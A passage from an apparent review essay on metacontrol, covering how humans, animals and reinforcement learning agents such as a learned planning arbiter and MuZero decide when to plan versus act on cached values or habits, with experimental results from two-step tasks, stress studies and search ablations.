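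Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed in 2017 that people choose between mental strategies in much the same way. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes Lieder and Griffiths's model as a contextual bandit, a learner that observes some features of its situation, picks one option and sees only the result of that option. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) explains that the learner tracks how well a strategy worked and how much time and effort it took, then updates its prediction for similar problems. Lieder and Griffiths tested the model in four learning tasks, and the results supported it over three simpler accounts of strategy choice.

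In 2018, Lieder and colleagues applied the idea to cognitive control, the effort people put into overriding automatic responses. Sripada reports that in four separate tests, a model that learned the value of control explained people's behaviour better than simple association or a rule of repeating whatever had just worked. This is good evidence that people learn when to think harder, although other learning rules might explain the same results.

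### How a learned arbiter can fail

The weights are a kind of cached value. They summarise how much planning has helped before, and they can go out of date. Suppose a robot with the weights 0.32 and −0.34 has taken the same corridor for months. Its cached values have an uncertainty of 0.5 and a difference of 2, so it predicts a gain of 0.16 − 0.68 = −0.52 and doesn't plan. If someone blocks the corridor overnight and updates the robot's map, planning would be very useful. But neither feature has changed, so the robot sets off down the corridor anyway.

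The agent may also be slow to correct such a mistake. It can learn what planning gains only by planning and comparing the result with the action it would otherwise have taken. An agent that has learned not to plan in some type of situation therefore gets no new evidence about planning there unless it sometimes plans even when it predicts that planning isn't worthwhile.

How well the arbiter chooses depends largely on which features it uses. If a new situation raises the agent's uncertainty, the arbiter will tend to call the planner. But if a situation looks familiar and requires a different action, the arbiter may rely on cached values that no longer apply.

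### A robot that learns when to plan

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained an arbiter of this kind and tested it on five simulated tasks. The fast controller is a reactive policy, which stores what to do in each situation but not how good each action is. It consists of four neural networks that learned to copy a planner's actions. Most tasks had 20 layouts, and the networks trained on half of them. The planner worked well on every layout because it had a perfect model of the world.

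Each action takes one unit of time. A plan of k steps takes 0.5 × k units to compute, so a ten-step plan takes 5 units to compute and 10 to carry out. At each choice, the arbiter selects either one reactive step or a short, medium or long plan. The agent carries out the whole plan before the arbiter chooses again.

The arbiter learned by trial and error to reach the goal as quickly as possible. For each of the last four decisions, its inputs were an uncertainty score from the four networks, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice. None of these requires search. Labiosa and Hanna did not give it the layout, because then it could have performed poorly on unfamiliar layouts, as the reactive policy did.

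The tasks were pushing three boxes onto targets, fetching a key to open a door, moving a robot arm around obstacles, finding a way through a maze, and steering freely around objects. The table gives the average time for planning and acting, so lower numbers are better. The last column shows the share of the arbiter's choices that were reactive.

| Task | Learned arbiter | Always react | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans | Reactive choices |
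|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 | 44% |
| Door and key | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Steering | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 20% |

The arbiter was faster than every fixed strategy on all five tasks. It took 59% less time than the best fixed strategy with the robot arm and 46% less with the boxes, but only 4% less in steering. The agent was reactive for a smaller share of its steps than of its choices, because one plan covers many steps. With the robot arm, 77% of its choices were reactive, but they covered only about 36% of its steps, assuming it carried out every plan in full.

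Labiosa and Hanna also removed the arbiter's inputs one at a time and retrained it. Its average time over the five tasks was 24.1 with all the inputs, 25.7 without the distance, 27.0 without the previous choice, 36.8 without the uncertainty score and 43.5 without the history. Without the uncertainty score, it clearly beat the best fixed strategy only with the robot arm. The arbiter pushed boxes faster without the distance, though, in 20.9 units.

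The arbiter also adapted to changes in the tasks. It planned less when the networks had trained on more of the layouts, and not at all when they had trained on all of them. It also planned less when planning took longer, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. It had learned when to plan but not how far ahead. Sezener and colleagues' model, by contrast, predicts shallower searches when each step takes longer. When some actions went wrong at random, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. This makes sense, because the agent couldn't revise a plan partway through if an action went wrong.

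In a further experiment with the boxes, the door and the maze, the networks kept learning from the agent's plans. Their uncertainty fell, and the arbiter gradually stopped planning altogether. This is amortization, since each plan also trained the networks and so reduced the need for later planning. Labiosa and Hanna have not yet tested whether the arbiter would go back to planning if the reactive policy got worse.

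The comparisons don't show how much the learning contributed, because each alternative in the table uses a single method for every choice. A simple rule of planning whenever the uncertainty score exceeds a threshold might have done nearly as well, but Labiosa and Hanna did not report testing one.

### When the uncertainty score is wrong

In the tasks where the robot arm moves or the agent steers freely, the uncertainty score measures how much the four networks' actions differ. In the other three tasks, it is the entropy of their average prediction, which is low when the average strongly favours one action. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. If two networks give left a probability of 0.99 and the other two give right 0.99, the average is 50–50 and the score is 0.69, the highest possible. If all four give left 0.99, the score is 0.06, even if going left would be disastrous.

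All four networks learned from the same planner on the same layouts, so they could easily share a mistake. If the way out was on the left in every maze they trained on, they might all confidently turn left in a new maze where it is on the right. The arbiter would then be unlikely to choose planning. Labiosa and Hanna did not test this case separately.

The arbiter's other inputs offer some protection. If the agent keeps moving without getting closer to the goal, the arbiter can learn to call the planner. In the steering task, the reactive policy sometimes got stuck on an object, and the arbiter seemed to detect this and switch to planning. But the arbiter gets this evidence only after the agent has acted. If the agent has already pushed a box into the wrong corner, planning can't get it out.

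An agent could also plan on a small random share of its decisions, whatever the score. If it plans 2% of the time, it will make 49 confident mistakes on average before it catches one, compared with 4 if it plans 20% of the time. If a plan takes 5 extra units of time, the lower rate adds an average of 0.1 units per decision and the higher rate adds 1. The higher rate is worthwhile if mistakes are serious, but if a single mistake could be disastrous, planning every time is safer.

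To find these errors, an observer should change which action is best without changing the arbiter's inputs. If the agent plans when given enough time and directly told to, but not on its own, the fault is in how it decides when to plan.

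## Testing people and animals: stakes, mental load, time pressure and stress

Experimenters can't directly observe a person's decision to plan, so they change the situation and measure the effect. They can raise the reward for a good choice, make planning harder, occupy part of the person's memory, rush them or put them under stress. They also need to measure planning repeatedly. A devaluation test is poorly suited to this because it usually gives one result per animal, after a single change in the food's value. Most experiments with people therefore use a task in which the best choice keeps changing.

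### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people make two choices on each of 201 trials. The first choice, between two symbols, led to one of two coloured screens. For example, the left symbol might lead to the blue screen 70% of the time and the green screen 30% of the time, while the right symbol did the reverse. On each screen, the person chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These four chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

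The two controllers respond differently to outcomes that follow a rare transition. Suppose every option starts with a value of 0.5, and a person picks the left symbol, makes a rare transition to green, and wins. The win raises the value of the winning green symbol to 0.75. A planner then calculates that the left symbol is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and the right symbol 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so it switches to the right. A cache that credits the win directly to the first choice raises the left symbol to 0.75 and leaves the right at 0.5, so it repeats the left.

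| Previous trial | Planner's next first choice | Cache's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, win | switch | repeat |
| Rare transition, no win | repeat | switch |

People's choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that runs both controllers and mixes their values:

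value used = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

The median w was 0.39, so cached values had the larger influence. In the example above, a person with this weight would value the left symbol at 0.68 and the right at 0.57, so they would tend to choose the left again. Someone with a w above about 0.71 would tend to switch to the right.

Later experiments usually find a mixture too, but the weight varies a lot. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, reports an average w of 0.63. Researchers have used the task mostly with people, as *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* points out, so most animal evidence still comes from devaluation.

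### Planning with a wrong model

The fitted weight measures caching only if people understand the task. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued that many do not, and showed in simulations that a pure planner with a mistaken model can look like a mixture of planning and caching. For example, a participant might believe that choosing one of the first symbols brings bad luck on whichever screen comes next. A win after choosing that symbol then makes it seem less unlucky, even if the transition was rare. The participant becomes more likely to choose it again, just as if they were relying on cached values, although they are using a model of the task.

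Feher da Silva and Hare also gave people more detailed instructions, with a story that explained each part of the task. Those participants planned almost all the time and showed little or no sign of simple caching. This is a serious problem for the two-step task, because if caching ran automatically in everyone, rewording the instructions should not remove it.

A 2023 follow-up challenged two further claims. In 2011, Daw and colleagues had found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected both cached and planned values in about the proportions that fitted each person's choices. Feher da Silva, Hare and others attributed such findings to flawed analysis. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found no sign of cached-value prediction errors in that region. They also found that the clearer instructions reduced people's mental effort while making their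 planning more accurate. This counts against the idea that people cache in this task to save effort. But planning may still take more effort than caching, since people with poor instructions may have been working hard with a complicated and wrong model.

Misunderstanding the task may also explain differences between groups of people. In *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021) recorded brain activity in 192 people to find out why those with compulsive tendencies plan less in the task. They linked the weaker planning to a poor internal model of the task, based on how strongly people reacted to unexpected transitions. A low w in such a group is therefore weak evidence of stronger habits.

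Another possibility is that people plan, but treat two key presses as a single action. Someone who wins after pressing left and then right may repeat the whole sequence, which also looks like caching at the first choice. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) describes experiments designed to distinguish caching from planning with such sequences, and reports evidence that people do both.

### Raising the stakes

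If people weigh the benefit of planning against its effort, they should plan more when a good choice earns more. The original two-step task can't test this well, because planning hardly improves the reward. Suppose the best symbol on one screen pays 60% of the time and the best on the other pays 50%. The better first choice then pays 57% of the time and the worse one 53%. People also need many trials to learn such small differences from wins and losses, and the chances of winning have drifted by then.

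Kool and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents and found no consistent relationship between how much an agent planned and how much it earned. Among 197 people, the correlation was only 0.10. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), they designed a version of the task in which planning does increase earnings. Each trial begins on one of two screens, each with two spaceships. On each screen, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. The number of points each planet gives changes over time.

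A planner that finds a good reward on the first planet will fly there from either screen. A learner that relies on cached values credits only the ship it took, so the reward doesn't affect its next choice if the other screen comes up. In this version of the task, the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.55 among 184 people. People also planned more than in the original task.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman varied the stakes in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). A cue at the start of each trial told people whether its rewards would be multiplied by five. In the new task, 98 people planned more when the stakes were high, and the median w rose from 0.65 to 0.87. The average increase was 0.32 standard deviations. In the original task, 100 people showed no reliable change in planning, with an average increase of 0.05 standard deviations. They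 had noticed the stakes, because their choices, like those in the new task, became less random when more was at stake.

The comparison between the tasks is the strongest part of this evidence. If people simply planned whenever a lot was at stake, they would have planned more on high-stakes trials in both tasks, but they did so only in the new one. They seem to have had some estimate of whether planning would earn them more. The rule that picks the less uncertain controller can't explain this result, because multiplying a reward by five doesn't make either controller more accurate. Keramati and colleagues' time-cost rule could explain the increase in the new task if people multiply their cached values by five on high-stakes trials. But it assumes that planning is perfect, so it would also predict an increase in the original task.

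People find it easier to act when they might gain a reward and to hold back when they might be punished, even when the opposite response is correct. According to *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, larger rewards and punishments made people respond more slowly but did not reduce this Pavlovian bias.

### Making planning harder

Kool, Gershman and Cushman, in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018), varied the effort of planning instead of the reward. On short trials, people chose one of three spaceships, each of which flew to a different planet. On long trials, they first chose a space station, which determined the two spaceships they could choose from next. Both kinds of trial had the same planets and points, but the first choice on a long trial required looking two steps ahead.

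The four experiments had about 100 participants each. In the second, people had ten seconds per choice instead of two and were trained more thoroughly on where each option led. The third and fourth used rewards that gave planning no advantage on either kind of trial.

| Experiment | Average w on short trials | Average w at the start of long trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two seconds per choice | 0.70 | 0.50 |
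| 2. Ten seconds, more training | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 3. Planning earns no more than caching, two seconds | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 4. Planning earns no more than caching, ten seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

People planned less at the start of long trials in all four experiments. In the first two, w recovered at the second choice of a long trial, where the planet was only one step away. The lower w at the start could reflect either less accurate planning or less willingness to plan, and the second experiment tried to separate these explanations. On a few trials, a diamond worth 200 points appeared on one planet, where the usual maximum was nine. People took the right first step towards it on 92% of short trials and 88% of long ones. The 54 people who never made a mistake on these trials still planned less at the start of ordinary long trials.

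People could find their way to a planet when it was worth a lot, yet they planned less when it was worth little, which fits a trade-off between reward and effort. However, the diamond trials were easier in one respect, because people knew exactly which planet to aim for. On ordinary trials they had to remember the recent rewards at three planets and compare the routes to them, so someone could be perfect on the diamond trials and still make mistakes on the ordinary ones.

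Planning earned nothing extra in the last two experiments. If it also takes effort, an agent that has worked this out should stop planning altogether. People planned less in these experiments than in the second, but w was still around 0.5 or 0.6. They may not have had enough trials to discover that planning was useless, or they may generally expect it to help.

Kim and colleagues had found that people tended to plan more when they had four options instead of two. The results may differ because Kool and colleagues made people look further ahead, while Kim and colleagues gave them more options at one step. Having more options may also make a good plan both more valuable and more demanding. To change only the effort of planning, an experimenter has to check how much planning earns in each condition, as Kool and colleagues did with simulations.

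### Thinking time in online chess

Russek and colleagues tested the trade-off outside the laboratory, in 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to estimate what a player would gain by thinking. A search one move deep gave the move a player might make without thinking, and a search 15 moves deep gave the best move and the chance of winning after each of the two moves. Thinking is worth 0.30 if the quick move leaves a 45% chance of winning and the best move a 75% chance, and nothing if both searches choose the same move.

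Players took longer over positions where thinking was more valuable. When the value of thinking rose from 0 to 0.4, they spent about 0.67 seconds more on a position in games with one minute per player, and about 6.7 seconds more in games with ten minutes, which is roughly 1% of a player's total time in both cases. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the value of thinking, although the difference was modest.

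A player can't know before thinking whether the quick move is best. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves have similar but uncertain values. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It also predicted longer thinking in positions where the deep search confirmed the quick move, as metareasoning theory implies it should.

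The researchers measured how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Under the rule based on average reward, every second is worth the same, so a benefit four times as large justifies four times as much thinking. In chess, each further second spent on a move lowers the chance of winning more than the last, and the effect is larger when the clock is low. If the total loss grows with the square of the time spent, a benefit four times as large justifies only twice as much thinking. Players' thinking time likewise grew more slowly than the benefit.

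The fit is worse within a single game. The best policy would be to move faster as the clock runs down, but players moved slowest with an intermediate amount of time left. Prepared openings may explain the fast early moves. Other causes could flatten the curve, since people's response times often rise more slowly than the difficulty of a choice. Russek and colleagues did not assign players to positions, so some other feature of difficult positions may have slowed them. The study is good evidence that people think longer where thinking helps, but thinking time alone doesn't show whether a quick move comes from a cached value, a remembered pattern or a short search.

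### Occupying working memory

If planning needs working memory, people should plan less when their working memory is occupied. Ross Otto, Samuel Gershman and colleagues tested this in 2013, and Kool and colleagues describe the method. On some trials of the two-step task, people saw two numbers that differed in value and in printed size, such as a small 8 and a large 3. They had to remember both until the end of the trial, when a prompt asked which side had shown the number with the greater value or the greater size. On these trials, cached values strongly influenced their choices, and planning had almost no influence.

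In a related experiment, Smittenaar and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that is important for working memory and control. People then relied more on cached values, which makes it less likely that the result with numbers came only from the distraction of doing two things at once.

Practice can stop memory load from reducing planning, though. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, let people practise the two-step task for two days before testing them with the same kind of load. The load no longer reduced their planning, and a second study found the same. So planning doesn't always use the working memory that the load occupies. An agent that has practised planning may have less reason to fall back on cached values, even when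 it is busy.

Practised people may also have stopped planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a person could learn the rule "if green has been paying, choose right". The rule produces the same choices as planning after both common and rare transitions, and following it doesn't require calculating where each symbol leads. A person could store it after enough practice and use it while remembering numbers. To distinguish the rule from planning, an experimenter would have to make a change that the rule doesn't cover, such as announcing that the left symbol now usually leads to green.

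Load has other effects besides shifting control. *Of goals and habits* describes an experiment by Worthy and Maddox in which load moved people away from a rule of repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss, and towards gradual learning from reward. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, load slowed people's learning and made their choices more random, but did not change the balance between learned actions and automatic reactions to reward and punishment.

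### Rushed responses and hidden habits

A person may rarely show a habit because they have time to correct it. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues looked for such habits by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. People practised for four days, pressing a particular key for each symbol that appeared. The experimenters then changed the keys for some symbols. People learned the new keys easily and made few mistakes when they had enough time, but they often pressed the old key when they had only about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to respond.

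With even less time, participants could only guess, because they had prepared neither response. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that people who see a symbol first prepare the practised response, then replace it a moment later with one based on the current goal. More practice made the old response ready sooner and so more likely to appear. The result shows that a habit can exist without affecting ordinary behavior. But it doesn't show that participants stored a value, because they could have stored a direct link from each symbol to a key.

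This may help explain why psychologists have had so much trouble producing habits in people, as measured by devaluation tests. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. Two were attempts to replicate the best-known success, from 2009. In two others, people worked to avoid something unpleasant, and in the fifth they had to stop responding for outcomes that no longer earned anything. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues reported a larger test, in which four laboratories agreed on their methods in advance, and again found no overall effect of the amount of training.

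The failures show that the classic result from overtrained rats is hard to reproduce in people, at least with the amounts of training that fit into an experiment. Participants may still have formed habits, since they generally had time to replace a habitual response. A researcher who finds a person sensitive to devaluation should therefore test them again under time pressure before concluding that they have no habit. Time pressure had a similar effect on planning in Keramati and colleagues' three-step task, where people with less time searched less far ahead.

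Pool and colleagues also found that people who reported little emotional stress seemed to become more habitual with training, while those who reported a lot were already habitual after moderate training. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs a separate test.

### Stress

Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf had found a similar effect of stress in 2009. Some of their participants held a hand in ice water while someone watched, and others went through a milder procedure. Everyone then learned two actions that each earned a different food, and ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. In a final test without food, the unstressed participants favoured the action for the other food, but the stressed participants did not.

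They also knew less about which action earned which food, and planning requires this knowledge. Because the stress came before training, it may have kept people from learning what they needed to plan later. An experiment that applies stress only after people have learned the task, and checks what they remember, would better test for a change in control.

In the same year, Eduardo Dias-Ferreira and colleagues reported that long-lasting stress has similar effects in rats. After several weeks of unpredictable stress, the rats kept pressing a lever when they no longer wanted the food it delivered, and when food arrived just as often without a press. Parts of the brain involved in goal-directed action had shrunk, and a part involved in habits had grown. The study links the behavior to physical changes in the brain, but weeks of stress may affect learning, appetite and movement as well as the choice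 between controllers.

Otto, Raio and colleagues (2013) tested how stress affects people's choices in the two-step task. Fifty-six people took a memory test and then put a hand in either ice water or room-temperature water (Science News, *When stressed, the brain goes ‘cheap’*). The experimenters measured the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. People with a stronger cortisol response planned less, while the influence of cached values stayed about the same. Stress had less effect on people with a larger working memory capacity, perhaps because they still had enough capacity to plan.

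Results from other studies are less consistent. *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* (2017) found that stress made people more likely to avoid an option after it had turned out badly, but didn't change their planning. *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact* (2017) compared 95 people by their lifetime stress. Those with high stress planned less, but only if they scored low on a test of mental speed. This fits the idea that spare mental capacity offers some protection, although the comparison couldn't establish what caused the difference.

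Brain recordings suggest one way that stress might reduce planning. Meier, Staresina and colleagues (2022), in *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*, found that stress weakened the brain's representation of outcomes and strengthened its representation of responses. Representing outcomes poorly makes it harder for an animal or person to plan, whatever cached values they have. The evidence that stress makes behavior less goal-directed is fairly good, but it doesn't establish whether cached values control behavior instead.

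### Habits that contain no values

Most of these experiments would come out the same way if the habit were the value-free kind that Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe, which grows through repetition alone. In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig give a rule for how it grows. Each time the agent takes an action,

new habit strength = old habit strength + α × (1 − old habit strength)

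and the strength of every other action in that situation shrinks by the same fraction α. If α is 0.05 and the strength starts at 0, it reaches 0.64 after 20 repetitions and 0.99 after 100. Their model also includes an arbiter that gives habits more control when the agent's actions have little effect on how much reward it gets. The model can therefore explain why interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules.

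This reading changes what the two-step task measures. A habit without values makes people repeat their last choice whether or not it won. The 17 people in the original experiment tended to do this, and Daw and colleagues treated the tendency separately from both controllers. The usual sign of caching is that people repeat a choice more often after a win, which a habit without values can't produce. If Miller and colleagues are right, w is a poor measure of habits, and a person with a low w may have weak habits.

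Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, tested 70 people for repetition bias. Participants had six seconds to make four moves across a grid, trying to collect a point total as close as possible to a target. The screen always highlighted one default route and showed how many points it would give. The target changed between trials, so the default was sometimes among the best routes and sometimes earned only about half of the maximum reward.

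In their model, the probability of taking a route is proportional to how well it fits the present goal, multiplied by a weight that grows each time the person takes it. Suppose that, based on the goal alone, a person would take a new route 70% of the time and a familiar one 30%, but the weight is 0.9 for the familiar route and 0.1 for the new one. The person then takes the familiar route 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 79% of the time. Policy compression uses a formula of the same form.

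A model with both parts explained people's choices better than one based on reward alone. The strength of the bias differed greatly between people. Twenty-two participants said they had deliberately used the default whenever it came close enough to the target. This is a sensible way to save effort under a deadline, but it would also produce a lot of repetition. Legler and colleagues say they were not testing whether people had formed habits. Their results support a repetition bias, but the bias could come partly from a deliberate strategy.

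### What to rule out before concluding that load led to caching

If w falls when people have to remember numbers during the two-step task, they may only have become more careless. For example, suppose a planner repeats a choice 80% of the time when the plan favours repeating and 20% when it favours switching. If load makes half of the choices random, these rates become 65% and 35%. The difference between them, which is the sign of planning, halves from 60 to 30 percentage points, but no sign of caching appears. The experimenter should therefore check that the influence of cached values has grown, or has at least shrunk less than that of planning. This check needs a sensitive method. When Kool and colleagues simulated people whose control shifted with the stakes in their new task, a standard regression detected the change in planning 99% of the time but the change in caching only 9% of the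 time.

A planner with a poor memory is harder to rule out. Suppose load makes the same planner forget half of the rare transitions and assume the usual screen appeared. After a rare win, the planner should switch, but half of the time it credits the win to the wrong screen and favours repeating. Its overall chance of repeating is therefore 50% after a rare win, compared with 80% after a common win. After a loss, the chance of repeating is 50% for rare transitions and 20% for common ones. Averaged across the two kinds of transition, this planner repeats 65% of the time after a win and 35% after a loss, which looks like an influence of cached values. The experimenter can reduce the problem by applying the load only at the moment of choice, after people have seen and remembered the last result. Asking them on some trials which screen they last visited would show whether they still remembered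 it under load.

The experimenter also has to work out whether people were unable or unwilling to plan under load. Raising the reward on some loaded trials would help, provided that planning earns more in the task than relying on cached values. If people plan more when the reward is higher, they had some capacity left and were saving effort.

Even if people clearly plan less, they may be using something other than cached values instead. In a better test, the possible explanations would predict different choices. People could learn two actions, one that earns five gold coins and one that earns two silver coins. Only one action would be available on each training trial, so that people took both equally often. The experimenter would then announce that gold coins are worthless, keep a reminder on the screen, and let people choose between the two actions while remembering numbers.

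A planner will choose silver. Someone who chooses at random, has only a value-free habit, or has forgotten which action earns which coin will choose each action about half the time. Only someone who still acts on what the actions used to earn will favour gold. That person might have stored only that the gold action is better, so the experimenter should also vary how much gold it earned in training. If people under load favour the gold action more strongly when it used to earn more, they are probably using a cached value.

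## Testing how much trained game-playing and control agents plan

Experimenters can only hinder a person's planning, but they can switch off a program's search, run it for longer or change the numbers inside its network. This makes four tests possible:

- Remove the search when the agent acts. The drop in its score shows how much planning at the moment of choice adds to what the agent has stored.
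- Give the agent more search, or extra steps to think before it moves. If it does better, it can use computation to improve its choices. If it doesn't, its stored policy may already be as good as possible, or its model of the world may be too inaccurate for search to help.
- Read a plan from the network's internal activity, alter it, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. This can reveal planning in an agent that has no separate search to remove.
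- Change the reward, as in a devaluation test. How quickly the agent adjusts can show whether it works out the worth of outcomes afresh.

### How MuZero combines a stored policy with search

Researchers have run the first two tests most thoroughly on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. MuZero has a network that outputs a policy prior, which gives a probability for each action before any search, and a value, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The value is cached, while the policy prior is closer to a value-free habit. MuZero also learns a model that predicts the reward and the next state after each action.

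Before every move, MuZero builds a search tree, one simulation at a time. In each simulation it works down the tree, taking the action with the highest

Q + 1.25 × policy prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

where Q is the average return that the search has found for the action so far. When it reaches an action it has not tried, it uses the value network to estimate what would follow, then updates Q for every action on the path. After the last simulation, it favours the action that it visited most.

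The search results are also used to train the network. The policy prior learns to match the search's visit counts, and the value output learns to predict the rewards that follow, plus a later search's estimate of the remaining rewards. This is amortization, since each search improves the network's output in similar situations later.

### What search adds when the agent acts

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these uses of search in eight tasks. Five were games: Ms. Pacman, Hero, a simplified Minipacman, 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the other three, the agent controlled a simulated pendulum (Acrobot), a running cheetah or a standing humanoid. The scores below run from 0 for an untrained random policy to 100 for full MuZero.

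| Where the agent used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, apart from looking one step ahead to compute learning targets | 46.7 |
| Only to compute learning targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions while gathering training data | 66.7 |
| For both during training, but not at test | 90.3 |
| For both during training, and at test | 100 |

Searching at test time added only 9.7 points in the median task, because most of the benefit of search was already in the stored policy by the end of training. Searching two steps deep during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go.

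The two exceptions were Go and Acrobot, where the scores without search at test were 55.5 and 32.6. With search, the Go agent won 72% of its games against a strong amateur-level program, and without search it won 40%. The difference was smaller in Sokoban, where the agent solved 97% of puzzles with search and 85% without. A Go player keeps facing new positions in which one wrong move can lose the game, so a stored response is less likely to be good enough. Acrobot gives rewards only rarely, for balancing a double pendulum upright, so small errors in the policy may lose most of the reward.

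The way search helps training also varies by task, which the medians don't show. The agent scored 0 in Sokoban when it used search only to gather data, and about 0 in Acrobot when it used search only for learning targets. In Minipacman, using search only to gather data gave a slightly higher score than full MuZero.

More search than the agents had used in training did not help much. They had trained with 50 simulations per move in most tasks. With 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than normal. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, while Minipacman got worse. Errors in the learned model can't be the only reason, because replacing it with an exact simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points. (Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed information that the agent could not normally see.)

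The value network was another source of error. Hamrick and colleagues tried a breadth-first search, which examines every action and ignores the policy prior. Performance fell sharply, even with the exact simulator. The value network had learned mostly from states the policy tends to reach, so it was probably least accurate about the actions the policy avoids.

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps agents cope with new situations by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then putting them in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but agents using it still scored well below those trained directly on the new kind of maze. MuZero relies on a cached value wherever its search stops, so it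 can plan well in a new maze only if that value is still roughly accurate there.

### Why the search depends on the stored policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined the learned model in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. Full MuZero search did substantially better than the policy prior in all three throughout training. The benefit was larger than Hamrick and colleagues found in most of their tasks, though it could come from the value network as well as the model.

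To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random play simulated in the model. With enough simulations, the search still improved on the policy prior in the first two tasks. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but the search never beat the prior. When they also removed the prior's guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in Breakout and the landing task.

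The model predicted rewards best for sequences of actions that the agent was likely to take. The policy prior therefore keeps the search where the model is accurate, as well as saving computation. But the search may never find an unusual action that is better.

This could make a searching agent fail a devaluation test. Suppose the policy prior gives action A a probability of 0.99 and action B a probability of 0.01, because A used to lead to a reward. The reward disappears, and the experimenter corrects the model, so the search now finds a value of 0 for A. B is worth 0.5, but the search treats its value as 0 until it tries it. By the formula above, the search examines A 99 times before it examines B once. With 50 simulations, it never discovers that B is better. B overtakes A in visits only after 199 simulations. (MuZero adds some random noise to the prior at the first step to encourage exploration,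 which this example leaves out.)

An observer would call this agent habitual if it were allowed 50 simulations and goal-directed if it were allowed 400, so a test that changes the reward should also vary the amount of search. Neither Hamrick and colleagues nor He and colleagues changed the reward after training, so they did not test how real MuZero agents respond to such a change.

### Chess networks with and without search

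Elo ratings, which measure chess strength, let researchers compare the benefit of search with that of better stored knowledge. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a 270-million-parameter network to play without tree search by learning from the evaluations of Stockfish, the leading chess program. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that this agent was rated 2895 in fast online games against people but only 2299 in a tournament between programs. Ratings from different groups of opponents are therefore not comparable.

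Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) rated several agents against the same opponents in *Chessformer*. Their network learned from games played by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a network with tree search, much as MuZero does. The network was rated 2374 when it played the move with the highest probability, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's network. Its rating rose to 2466 when it instead evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. This one-step search added 92 points and used about 20 times as much computation.

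With full tree search, versions of Leela that used this network won three computer tournaments, beating Stockfish in the final of one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. These ratings come from games against a different group of opponents than the 2374 rating, so the difference between 3444 and 2374 doesn't measure how much search adds.

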